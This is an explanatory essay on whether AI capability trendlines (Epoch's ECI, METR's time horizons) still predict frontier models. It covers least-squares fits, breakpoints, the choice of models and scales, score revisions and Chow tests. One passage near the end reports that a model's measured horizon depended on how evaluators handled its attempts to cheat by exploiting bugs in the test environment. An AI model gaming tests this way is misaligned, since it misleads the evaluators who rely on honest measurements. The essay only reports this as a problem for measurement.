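# Testing whether an AI capability trendline still predicts new frontier models

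## Capability trendlines and what it means for one to break

A capability trendline is a straight line fitted to AI models' test scores, plotted against their release dates. Its slope shows how fast AI has been improving, and extending it past the latest model predicts the scores of future models. Most trendlines use only frontier models, here meaning models that scored higher than every earlier release when they came out, because forecasters usually want to know how capable the best systems have become.

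When a new model lands some way off the line, it is hard to tell whether the trend still holds, because every past model also missed the line by a little and the new model's score is itself an estimate. Analysts also often draw two lines, one for models before some date and a steeper one for models after it, so "the trend" may mean either.

### Fitting the line

Suppose four models come out a year apart and score 99, 113, 117 and 131. Fitting a line by least squares, the standard method, gives score = 100 + 10 × years since the first release.

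| Years since first release | Score | Score on the line | Residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99 | 100 | −1 |
| 1 | 113 | 110 | +3 |
| 2 | 117 | 120 | −3 |
| 3 | 131 | 130 | +1 |

The 100 is the intercept, the line's height at year zero, and the 10 is the slope, in points per year. A residual is a model's score minus the line's value on the model's release date.

The least-squares line is the straight line with the smallest sum of squared residuals, here 1 + 9 + 9 + 1 = 20. A line through the first and last points has a slope of 10.7 and a larger sum, 22.2. To calculate the least-squares slope by hand, we subtract the average year (1.5) from each year and the average score (115) from each score, then multiply each pair of differences and add the products, which gives 50. Dividing this by the sum of the squared year differences, 5, gives a slope of 10. The least-squares line always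 passes through the point of averages, so its intercept is 115 − 10 × 1.5 = 100.

Squaring the residuals gives large misses extra weight, so one residual of 6 adds as much to the total as four residuals of 3. A single unusual model can therefore pull the line towards itself, especially if it comes at the end of the series. If a fifth model scores 150 in year 4, it sits 10 points above the old line. Refitting the line with that model raises the slope to 12 and the line's year 4 value to 146, which shrinks the miss to 4 points. A test of whether a new model fits the old trend therefore has to leave that model out of the fit.

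### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The scores have to come from somewhere, and a single benchmark (a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule) won't do for long. Weak models all score near 0% on it and strong ones all score near 100%, so it can only rank the models in between, and models pass through that middle range quickly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, got round this by stitching many benchmarks together. They gave each model one number for its capability, much as a chess player has an Elo rating, and each benchmark one number for its difficulty and another for how sharply scores rise as models improve. In its simplest form the model is

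expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and s its steepness. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Nobody observes C or D directly. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once, an approach close to item response theory, which examiners use to compare people who answered different questions. Two models that never took the same test become comparable as long as other models link the tests.

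The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a regularly updated version of this idea. The research group Epoch AI computes it from 41 benchmarks, and a model needs results on at least four of them to get a score. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI set them by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. One ECI point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. Points are not percentages, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130. A slope twice as steep as an earlier one does mean faster progress on this scale, but a slope of 14 points a year means nothing by itself.

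People disagree about whether equal steps on the ECI scale are equal gains in ability. Epoch AI says that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that modelling assumptions fix the size of the steps, as they do for IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. The objection seems right, but it matters little for predicting the next model's ECI, since the prediction and the outcome are on the same scale. It matters much more when someone concludes from an upward bend in the line that ability itself is growing faster, because an equally defensible scale could stretch the top less and flatten the bend.

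### METR's time horizon and the logarithmic axis

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, uses a more familiar unit. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon: the human working time of tasks that a model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the group pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages their successful times, falling back on estimates for the rest. It then runs the model six times on every task. The last step, in the description by Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, is to fit an S-shaped logistic curve to the chance of success against the logarithm of the human time. If t is the human time for a task and h the horizon, the curve is

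chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b governs how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours, not to how long the model works on its own. The model is usually several times faster than a human on tasks it can do. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks varies. GPT-5's horizon, for example, was put at 2 hours 17 minutes. When METR looked at its results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it had succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and been inconsistent on the rest. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer.

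METR plots horizons on a logarithmic axis because they grow exponentially. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports that the original chart runs from about two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 50 minutes for a version of Claude six years later. That 1,500-fold increase is between ten and eleven doublings, or one roughly every seven months. On an ordinary axis, almost all the early models would sit near the bottom. A logarithmic axis gives equal ratios equal height, so the step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from four to eight.

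If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d days, then after t days it is H₀ × 2^(t/d). Its base-2 logarithm is log₂H₀ + t/d, a straight line with slope 1/d. Exponential growth is therefore a straight line on a logarithmic axis, and least squares works on the logarithms just as it did on the invented scores. The residuals now correspond to ratios, so a model one doubling above the line has twice the horizon the line gives for its date. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months; at 196 days, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.6 in a year. METR (2026), using a larger set of tasks and only models since 2023, measured a doubling time of 131 days, which means growth by a factor of almost seven in a year.

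METR checked its choice of an exponential curve. On models released up to March 2025, the exponential fit the data much better than linear growth or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. METR also decided against an S-curve because growth had shown no sign of slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny changes in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling.

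One doubling, like one ECI point, is a unit on the chart. Going from two seconds to four takes up as much height as going from eight hours to sixteen, but equal height doesn't show that the two are equally big advances. When the ECI launched, a gain of about five points corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that rate held, steady progress in points would match a steady doubling time, but it was a rough observation at one moment and need not last.

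### Breakpoints, and two questions about them

A breakpoint is the date, or the change in the kind of model, at which a trendline's slope or level changes. If the break comes at time T, the line is a + bt before it and a + bt + c + k(t − T) after it, where c is a one-time jump and k is the change in slope.

Analysts can allow for either or both. In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI compared several descriptions of the same scores. One was a single line throughout. Another was either a single line or a line with one breakpoint, depending on which the data supported. A third fitted separate lines to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to all other models, so that both level and slope could differ. The third needs no breakpoint date, and the two kinds of model can overlap in time. Ho and colleagues point out that real accelerations may be more gradual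 than a single breakpoint allows, in which case the fitted date only roughly marks where the curve turned.

Once there is a breakpoint, "does the trend still hold?" can mean either "does the pre-break line still predict later models?" or "does the post-break line continue to predict them?" A breakpoint means that the pre-break line no longer does. The post-break line may also fail, since a trend that changed once can change again.

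Figures that Epoch AI published in September 2026 show how much a prediction can depend on which trendline is extended. They cover 23 frontier models, each of which set a record among either reasoning or non-reasoning models. The pre-break line is fitted to the ten non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and rises about 6 points a year. The post-break line is fitted to the thirteen reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and rises about 14 points a year. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. Extended to its release date, the pre-break line gives 143.7, almost 19 points too low, while the post-break line gives 162.0. The pre-break line has plainly stopped predicting the frontier. The post-break line's half-point miss is much weaker evidence that it will last, because Claude Fable 5 is one of the thirteen models used to fit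 it.

### Four outcomes for a new model

Go back to the four invented models and let three more arrive. The old line gives 140, 150 and 160 for them.

| Outcome | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On the line | 141 | 149 | 161 |
| Lone outlier | 150 | 149 | 161 |
| Level shift | 150 | 160 | 170 |
| New slope | 150 | 170 | 190 |

In year 4 the last three rows are identical. Nothing about a score of 150 reveals whether the next models will fall back to the old line, run parallel to it from a higher level, or pull away from it at twice the old pace. Only later models can separate these cases, unless someone has other evidence about how the developer built the new one. (All of them have mirror images below the line.)

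A model can miss the line slightly and still fit the trend. The four original residuals were as large as 3 points, so a miss of 1 point doesn't suggest a break. For real models, Epoch AI draws a 90% prediction interval, the range in which the next frontier model's score should fall nine times in ten if the trend continues. For 12 November 2026, the line predicts a score of 168.0, with an interval from 164.5 to 174.1. The interval spans nearly ten points, or about eight months of progress at the current slope, so scores could at first stay within it even after quite a large change of pace.

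A lone outlier may be a real leap that nobody follows up, or a noisy measurement. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes a case where it was hard to tell which. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, which was above the previous trend. But the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already do some of the hardest tasks in the set. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. An outlier can also hide a return to trend if only record-setters count as frontier models. In the table, the year-5 model is back on the line, but its score of 149 is below the record of 150, so a chart of record-setters leaves it out and doesn't show the return until a year later.

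Whether an analyst can tell a level shift from a new slope can depend on which models they have data on. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single step up at Claude Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged. He thinks that adding the company's unreleased models rules out that explanation.

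Whether a trendline has broken also depends on the measure. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, some commentators said the model had broken the graph. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that it was not far off trend on the ECI, which covers much more than software. METR had warned when it posted the data point that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A model in that range may well be above the trendline, but the chart can't reliably show how far above.

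### Who relies on the lines

Forecasters rely on trendlines most openly. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, called METR's measure the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. Witkin disputes that judgement in *Against the METR graph*, partly on the grounds that the tasks are unrealistic. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than such extrapolations imply. If so, a trendline can keep predicting benchmark results while misleading people about what they wanted to forecast. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that Wall Street is also studying METR's chart, for signs that the boom is tapering off or speeding up.

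Evaluators use changes in slope to judge individual companies. METR did this with Anthropic in November 2026 and, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), put the company's pace since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier pace.

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, refers to "double the rate of progress" in aggregate capabilities, meaning as much progress in one year as two years would bring at baseline. The baseline has to reflect both the rate the company would expect and the fastest rate it has observed over at least three model generations, in each case without significant help from AI in the research. In the invented series, the frontier rises 19 points in year 4, from 131 to 150, which is nearly double the usual 10 whether the new model is an outlier, a level shift or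 the start of a steeper line. The policy also requires it to be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, in such a way that the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration. A one-time jump could meet the numerical condition and fail this one, but someone would have to judge that before the year-5 model existed.

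## Choosing the measure, the models and the version of the scores

Before fitting a line, an analyst has to pick a scale, a list of models and a version of their scores. Any of these choices can produce a breakpoint that another reasonable choice would remove.

### The scale

Suppose the best time horizon in five successive years is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. The points lie on a straight line on a logarithmic axis, because the horizon doubles every year, but they curve upwards on a linear axis. Two straight lines will fit that curve much better than one, so an analyst who fits two lines will find a breakpoint even though the doubling time never changed.

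METR's figures for two Anthropic models show that the apparent size of a capability gain depends on the unit. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. In minutes, that gain is larger than all the progress from zero to Opus 4.5, but it is only 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-2's two seconds and Opus 4.5. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, the essay that likened the ECI to IQ, finds the comparison in minutes absurd and uses it to argue that hours can't be the natural unit of capability.

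Lewis doubts that capability has a natural unit. A test can show that one model is better than another, but someone who gets six sums right out of ten isn't 50% better at maths than someone who gets four. The ECI uses an S-shaped curve to convert test scores into gaps in capability. With the steepness s set to 1, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Those sizes depend on the shape of the curve, which Epoch AI chose by convention, and other curves could fit the scores about as well. Lewis concedes that using a different curve would not change the broad picture.

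The larger worry is that people write benchmarks to tell current models apart. Many of the new benchmarks since 2024 test maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are what reasoning models are good at. Adding them tilts the ECI's measure of "general capability" towards those strengths, so some of its upward bend in 2024 could come from the choice of benchmarks. Similarly, METR's task set combines very short software tasks with longer ones from another collection, and the trend steepens at about the point where models progress from the first group to the second. If Lewis is right, the two measures could be distorted in the same way, and their agreement on an acceleration in 2024 is weaker evidence than it looks, though Lewis calls the case far from conclusive.

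A statistical re-analysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), gives more direct evidence that doublings differ in size. It recomputes the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A steadily improving series of models would move quickly through the easy range and then appear to slow down. GPT-4 was near the bottom of that range in 2023, and Lee puts o1, from December 2024, at 40 minutes, so the scale may explain part of the fast growth between them. It can't explain fast growth since then in the same way, because the later doublings were harder.

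Stretching the scale doesn't change whether many forecasting claims are true, as long as the models stay in the same order. These include "A model will score above 170 by the end of the year" and statements that a model beat or missed its predicted score. The claim that "AI is improving more than twice as fast as before the break" needs the extra assumption that a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale.

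### What the measure covers

Trendlines for two measures can also bend at different dates because the measures track different things. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed comparing base models, before the later training that teaches them to reason or act as assistants, by their perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Improvement picks up again with GPT-5.3, in early 2026.

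On the ECI, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are 27 points apart, and the bend comes with the first reasoning models in September 2024. Mowshowitz attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress between the two models to later training, which perplexity leaves out. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is partly a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that it had little held-out text for the measurement.

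Epoch AI ran into a milder version of this in its April 2026 report. It found an acceleration on three measures but not on a fourth, WeirdML V2, where models have no access to external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their recent training on that kind of setup. It adds that it had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, which are easy to train on because a computer can check the answers. The same break may not have happened in other areas, such as legal judgement.

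### Which models count

The worked calculations from here on use Epoch AI's September 2026 table of 23 models, each a record-setter among models of its own kind.

| Release date | Model | Kind | ECI | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | Non-reasoning | 126.19 | 120.8–130.1 |
| 29 Feb 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Non-reasoning | 126.51 | 122.1–128.9 |
| 9 Apr 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | Non-reasoning | 127.61 | 123.0–128.8 |
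| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | Non-reasoning | 128.80 | 124.2–130.7 |
| 20 Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Non-reasoning | 130.00 | fixed |
| 12 Sep 2024 | o1-mini | Reasoning | 136.64 | 133.0–138.0 |
| 24 Sep 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Sept) | Non-reasoning | 132.69 | 128.5–133.8 |
| 22 Oct 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Oct) | Non-reasoning | 134.29 | 129.9–138.7 |
| 11 Dec 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash (Dec) | Non-reasoning | 135.16 | 124.3–136.9 |
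| 17 Dec 2024 | o1 | Reasoning | 142.67 | 140.9–143.7 |
| 5 Feb 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash (Feb) | Non-reasoning | 135.80 | 132.7–137.6 |
| 27 Feb 2025 | GPT-4.5 | Non-reasoning | 137.63 | 134.9–139.4 |
| 31 Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 144.63 | 142.6–147.3 |
| 16 Apr 2025 | o3 | Reasoning | 147.06 | 145.3–148.5 |
| 10 Jun 2025 | o3-pro | Reasoning | 147.51 | 146.0–151.3 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | Reasoning | 150.00 | fixed |
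| 7 Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | Reasoning | 150.29 | 148.9–152.5 |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Reasoning | 153.06 | 151.3–155.1 |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Reasoning | 155.07 | 153.0–157.2 |
| 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | Reasoning | 156.22 | 153.7–159.7 |
| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Reasoning | 158.55 | 156.1–161.2 |
| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Reasoning | 161.71 | 159.0–164.9 |
| 9 Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Reasoning | 162.48 | 159.3–165.8 |

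The intervals show how uncertain each score is. The two models that fix the scale have none.

Epoch AI treats every model up to and including GPT-4.5 as non-reasoning, apart from seven that it names, such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and treats every later model as reasoning. This rule is partly a shortcut, because some later models answer directly. In July 2025, for example, Alibaba released a "Thinking" version of one Qwen3 model, which scored 144.8, and an "Instruct" version that answers directly, which scored 139.0. The Instruct version scored higher than GPT-4.5, so a strict sort would have extended the non-reasoning series past February 2025.

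Reasoning and non-reasoning models overlap from September 2024. The last five non-reasoning models in the table beat earlier non-reasoning models but not the best reasoning model of the time. The stricter definition of a frontier model, which requires it to beat every earlier release, excludes these five non-reasoning models and leaves only five models before the break.

Choosing where to start the series also takes judgement. The data begin in January 2023, so the first record-setters are Meta's LLaMA models, released that February. The best of them, LLaMA-65B, scored 109.7. Epoch AI leaves them out because it considers GPT-4 the first true frontier model in the data. Refitting the pre-break line with and without the LLaMA models, while keeping the post-break line at 14.2 points a year, gives very different slope ratios (the slope after the break divided by the slope before it).

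| Models before the break | Number | Slope, points a year | Slope ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Records among non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 on | 10 | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| Records among all models, from GPT-4 on | 5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Epoch AI's ten plus LLaMA-65B | 11 | 9.8 | 1.4 |

The post-break models are the same thirteen in every row. Epoch AI's choice looks the most sensible of the three. LLaMA-65B seems to set a record only because the data start so late, and the five-model slope depends heavily on GPT-4's score, which could be off by several points. All three lines show faster progress after the break, but how much faster depends on which of a handful of old models are included.

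Counting only record-setters also favors models whose scores are overestimated over those whose scores are underestimated, because a model is included only if its estimated score beats all earlier estimates. GPT-5 Pro beat the previous record by 0.3 points, so a small error could have decided its inclusion. An analyst can avoid this bias by naming the flagship releases in advance, for instance each company's largest model, and keeping them whether or not they set a record. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both from July 2026, would presumably count as flagships, but they are missing from the table because neither beat Claude Fable 5. It is hard to decide what counts as a flagship, especially now that companies release several versions of a model on the same day.

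Another option is to record the best score available on each day. This produces hundreds of points but no new information, and it weights each model by how long its record stood, so GPT-4 would supply 352 points and GPT-4o only 38. A long gap between records shows up as a flat stretch, which is useful for tracking what people could use at the time, but the points repeat the same scores, so treating them as independent would be a mistake.

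If the list includes only one company's models, scores can rise faster than the frontier because the company is catching up. Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025 with a score of 143.0, four points behind the record, and Claude Fable 5 took the record 383 days later. Over that period Anthropic gained 18.6 points a year while the record rose by 14.7 a year, and closing the four-point gap accounts for the whole difference. Naam makes the same objection to reading Anthropic's public record as a sign that AI is speeding up its own development. The choice of endpoint matters just as much. If the comparison stops at Claude Opus 4.8, released twelve days before Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's rate is 14.5 points a year, about the same as the frontier's.

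Even within one company, the choice of models can change the shape of the break in the trendline. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's scores on the AECI, the company's internal version of the ECI, using only some of the models each time. In dprkay's fit, which leaves out Anthropic's Sonnet models, a jump at Claude Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matched the data quite well. METR included unreleased models and estimated that the slope became 1.9 times as steep. Infobae reports that Anthropic had arrived at 1.7 without the newest of these unreleased models.

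METR's public chart omits some models because each measurement takes at least a week or two. METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models, and in early September 2026 the list still had no entry for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. A gap between points on the chart may therefore mean that METR had not had time to measure the models released in between.

### Which version of the scores

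Models' scores change after the models are released because evaluators improve their tests and correct mistakes. The best-documented case is METR's January 2026 revision, Time Horizon 1.1.

METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the description or human time of another 53, generally because a task was confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks that take a human eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. METR also switched to different software for running the tests, which made little difference to the results.

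METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools, and some had been far from the frontier when they came out. The new doubling times, in days, were:

| Period | Old version | Time Horizon 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 onwards | 196 | 196 |
| 2023 onwards | 165 | 131 |
| 2024 onwards | 109 | 89 |

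METR describes the middle row as 20% more rapid progress. The doubling time is about a fifth shorter, so there are about a quarter more doublings a year (2.8 instead of 2.2). *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post about the update, said the most relevant news was that METR now estimated much faster AI progress. But the models were the same as in the previous version, so the new slope came from measuring them differently.

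These are the 50% horizons that moved, in minutes:

| Model | Old | New | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The older models' scores went down and the recent models' scores went up, which makes the trendline steeper. The gap between the first GPT-4, from 2023, and Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, grew from 5.7 doublings to 6.5. About four fifths of this apparent speed-up comes from GPT-4's lower score.

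The figure for the whole period stayed at 196 days partly because METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, but joined their old scores to the new ones. The overall slope is the same but the recent stretch is steeper, so the points now lie slightly further from a single straight line. A revision of the scores can therefore strengthen the case for a breakpoint even if no new models have been released.

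The new 131-day figure falls inside the old 95% confidence interval, which ran from 129 to 211 days. METR points out that this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, while the two versions share most of their tasks. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so that Time Horizon 1.1 measures a slightly different quantity. It considers the new set better overall, and the new horizons for recent models are more precise, but these improvements don't show that 131 days is the true value and 165 was wrong.

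A data vintage is the set of scores as they stood on a given date. Economists use the term for figures such as GDP, which statisticians keep revising. Claude Fable 5 had an ECI of about 161 in June 2026 and 162.5 in the September table, which Epoch AI built from the 1 September scores. The post-break line predicts 162.0, so the model is about a point below the trend in the June vintage and half a point above it in the September vintage. Strictly, the June score should be compared with a line fitted to June data.

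All ECI scores are estimated together, so a new benchmark or a few extra results can shift many models' scores at once. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have fixed scores, because they set the scale. The further a model's score is from theirs, the more room it has to shift. GPT-5.1's 90% interval is 2.3 points wide, while Claude Fable 5's is 6.4. The scores of the newest models, which matter most for testing whether the trend still holds, are therefore among those that may change most in a later version.

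Revisions to the scores are easy to account for. A forecaster should save a dated copy of the scores with the forecast. When a new model arrives, the forecaster should refit the line to the older models, using the same version of the scores as the new model's, and compare the new model with that line. Any difference between the refitted line and the saved one comes from revisions to the scores and is not evidence about the new model.

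### When the tests run out

Revisions matter most at the top of the scale, where METR has few tasks that the best models can't do. METR can't tell where a model's success rate falls to one half unless the model fails often enough. Suppose ten tasks take a human 30 hours each and the steepness b in METR's formula is 1. On average, a model with a 100-hour horizon should solve 7.7 of them and one with a 200-hour horizon should solve 8.7, so doubling the horizon adds only one success.

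Claude Opus 4.6 was already in this position in February 2026. Its interval of 5 to 66 hours covers 3.7 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling, and extends much further above the 12-hour estimate than below it. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. Becker remembered the estimate as 14½ hours, probably from a version before March, when METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting.

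Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a horizon of at least 16 hours for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview. This value is censored, meaning that only its lower limit is known. Plotting it as exactly 16 hours would put the model too low. If several stronger models followed and were also plotted at 16 hours, the line would flatten and suggest a slowdown, when the plateau would only reflect the limits of the task set. Leaving such models out avoids the false plateau but makes the chart useless for tracking the frontier. A better fit would treat 16 hours as a minimum and allow a wider range of slopes.

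Marcus pointed out in May that the same tasks leave plenty of headroom if models have to succeed 80% of the time. According to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at that level was about 4 hours, which is two doublings below 16 hours. At the pace since 2023, that headroom might last another eight or nine months. A 99% horizon wouldn't solve the problem, because METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result.

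Others extend the chart indirectly. Naam describes an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful available models can handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd converted this figure from Anthropic's AECI scores, so it can't serve as an independent check on METR's trend.

Cheating also made horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and scored its attempts to cheat, for example by exploiting bugs in the test environment. An analyst comparing horizons needs to know whether METR applied the same rules for cheating to each model.

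METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added more open-ended work and tasks that should take humans far longer than the old ones, and found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When AI models designed evaluations for METR staff, the staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

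The longer tasks should raise the ceiling, but they also create a new version of the measure. Testing whether the trend of early 2026 continued will require older models' scores on the new tasks, because the January revision changed the slope by a quarter, even though it changed the task set much less.

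## Finding a breakpoint and testing whether it is real

Two lines always fit a set of scores at least as well as one, because the two can be identical. A better fit is therefore evidence of a break only if the improvement is larger than the scatter of models around a trend would produce by chance.

### Testing a date chosen in advance

If an analyst already has a date in mind, the usual method is the Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow described in 1960. The analyst fits one line to all the models and adds up the squared residuals, then fits a separate line on each side of the date and adds up the squared residuals from both. Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*, gives the test statistic as

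F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂) / k] / [RSS₂ / (n − 2k)]

where RSS₁ and RSS₂ are the residual sums of squares for one line and for two, n is the number of models and k is the number of coefficients in each line, here two (an intercept and a slope). The top half is the improvement per extra coefficient, and the bottom half is the size of a typical squared residual. Without a break, F should be somewhere around 1. The analyst rejects the single line if F exceeds a critical value, usually the one that chance alone would exceed one time in 20.

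Epoch AI's September table groups its 23 models into reasoning and non-reasoning models rather than by date, but F is calculated the same way. A single line fitted to all 23 has an RSS of 292.1. Separate lines have an RSS of 33.1 for the ten non-reasoning models and 14.7 for the thirteen reasoning models, for a total of 47.8. F is therefore (244.3/2) / (47.8/19) = 48.5, far above the critical value of 3.5.

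A level shift alone could produce this F, so we test the slope on its own by comparing the two separate lines with two parallel lines, which can sit at different heights but must rise at the same rate. The parallel lines leave an RSS of 144.5. The two descriptions differ by one coefficient, so F is (144.5 − 47.8) / (47.8/19) = 38.4, against a critical value of 4.4. On these figures, both the level and the slope changed.

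### How much depends on GPT-4

The evidence about the slope leans heavily on one model. GPT-4 came out 352 days before the next model in the non-reasoning series, while the other nine all fall within a single year. Statisticians measure this kind of influence by leverage:

leverage = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²

where x is the model's release date and x̄ the average date. GPT-4's leverage is 0.1 + 0.58 = 0.68, so raising its score by one point would raise the line by 0.68 points on its release date. The average leverage of the ten models is only 0.2.

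Leaving GPT-4 out changes the results as follows.

| | With GPT-4 | Without GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-break slope, points a year | 6.4 | 10.8 |
| Post-break slope, points a year | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| Slope ratio | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| F for any difference between the lines | 48.5 | 47.6 |
| F for a difference in slope | 38.4 | 10.6 |

The overall F hardly changes, because the reasoning models still start well above the non-reasoning ones. The F for the slope falls by almost three quarters. It is still above the critical value, but the claimed speedup drops from more than twice as fast to about a third faster.

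Error in GPT-4's score explains only part of this. With the other scores unchanged, moving GPT-4's score to the bottom of its 90% interval gives a pre-break slope of 8.8 and a slope ratio of 1.6. Moving it to the top gives a slope of 4.7 and a ratio of 3.0. A line fitted to only the nine later models fits them almost exactly, with an RSS of 1.5. Extended back to March 2023, that line gives GPT-4 a score of 116.2, ten points below its estimated score and well outside the interval.

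The non-reasoning models improved unevenly, not at a steady 6.4 points a year. The record rose by only 0.3 points in the almost one year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then by 11 points in the following year. Keeping GPT-4 in the fit averages the flat year with the fast one, while dropping it leaves the flat year out. Neither slope is wrong, so anyone quoting a slope ratio should give it both with and without GPT-4.

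### Searching for the date

The Chow test assumes that the analyst chose the date without looking at the scores, which is rarely true. Hansen (1992) gives the example of the 1974 oil shock. Economists associate it with the start of a slowdown because they saw output slow afterwards, so testing for a break at 1974 on the same data isn't fair. Similarly, the launch of OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 is an obvious date to test partly because scores climbed so quickly after it.

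An analyst who can't honestly name a break date can calculate F for every possible date and take the largest. But the largest of many F values will be high even if there is no break, because each additional date is another chance to get a high value by luck. The usual critical values therefore don't apply, and *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) gives the ones to use instead. Standard theory can't treat the break date as one more coefficient to estimate, because the date has no meaning if there was no break.

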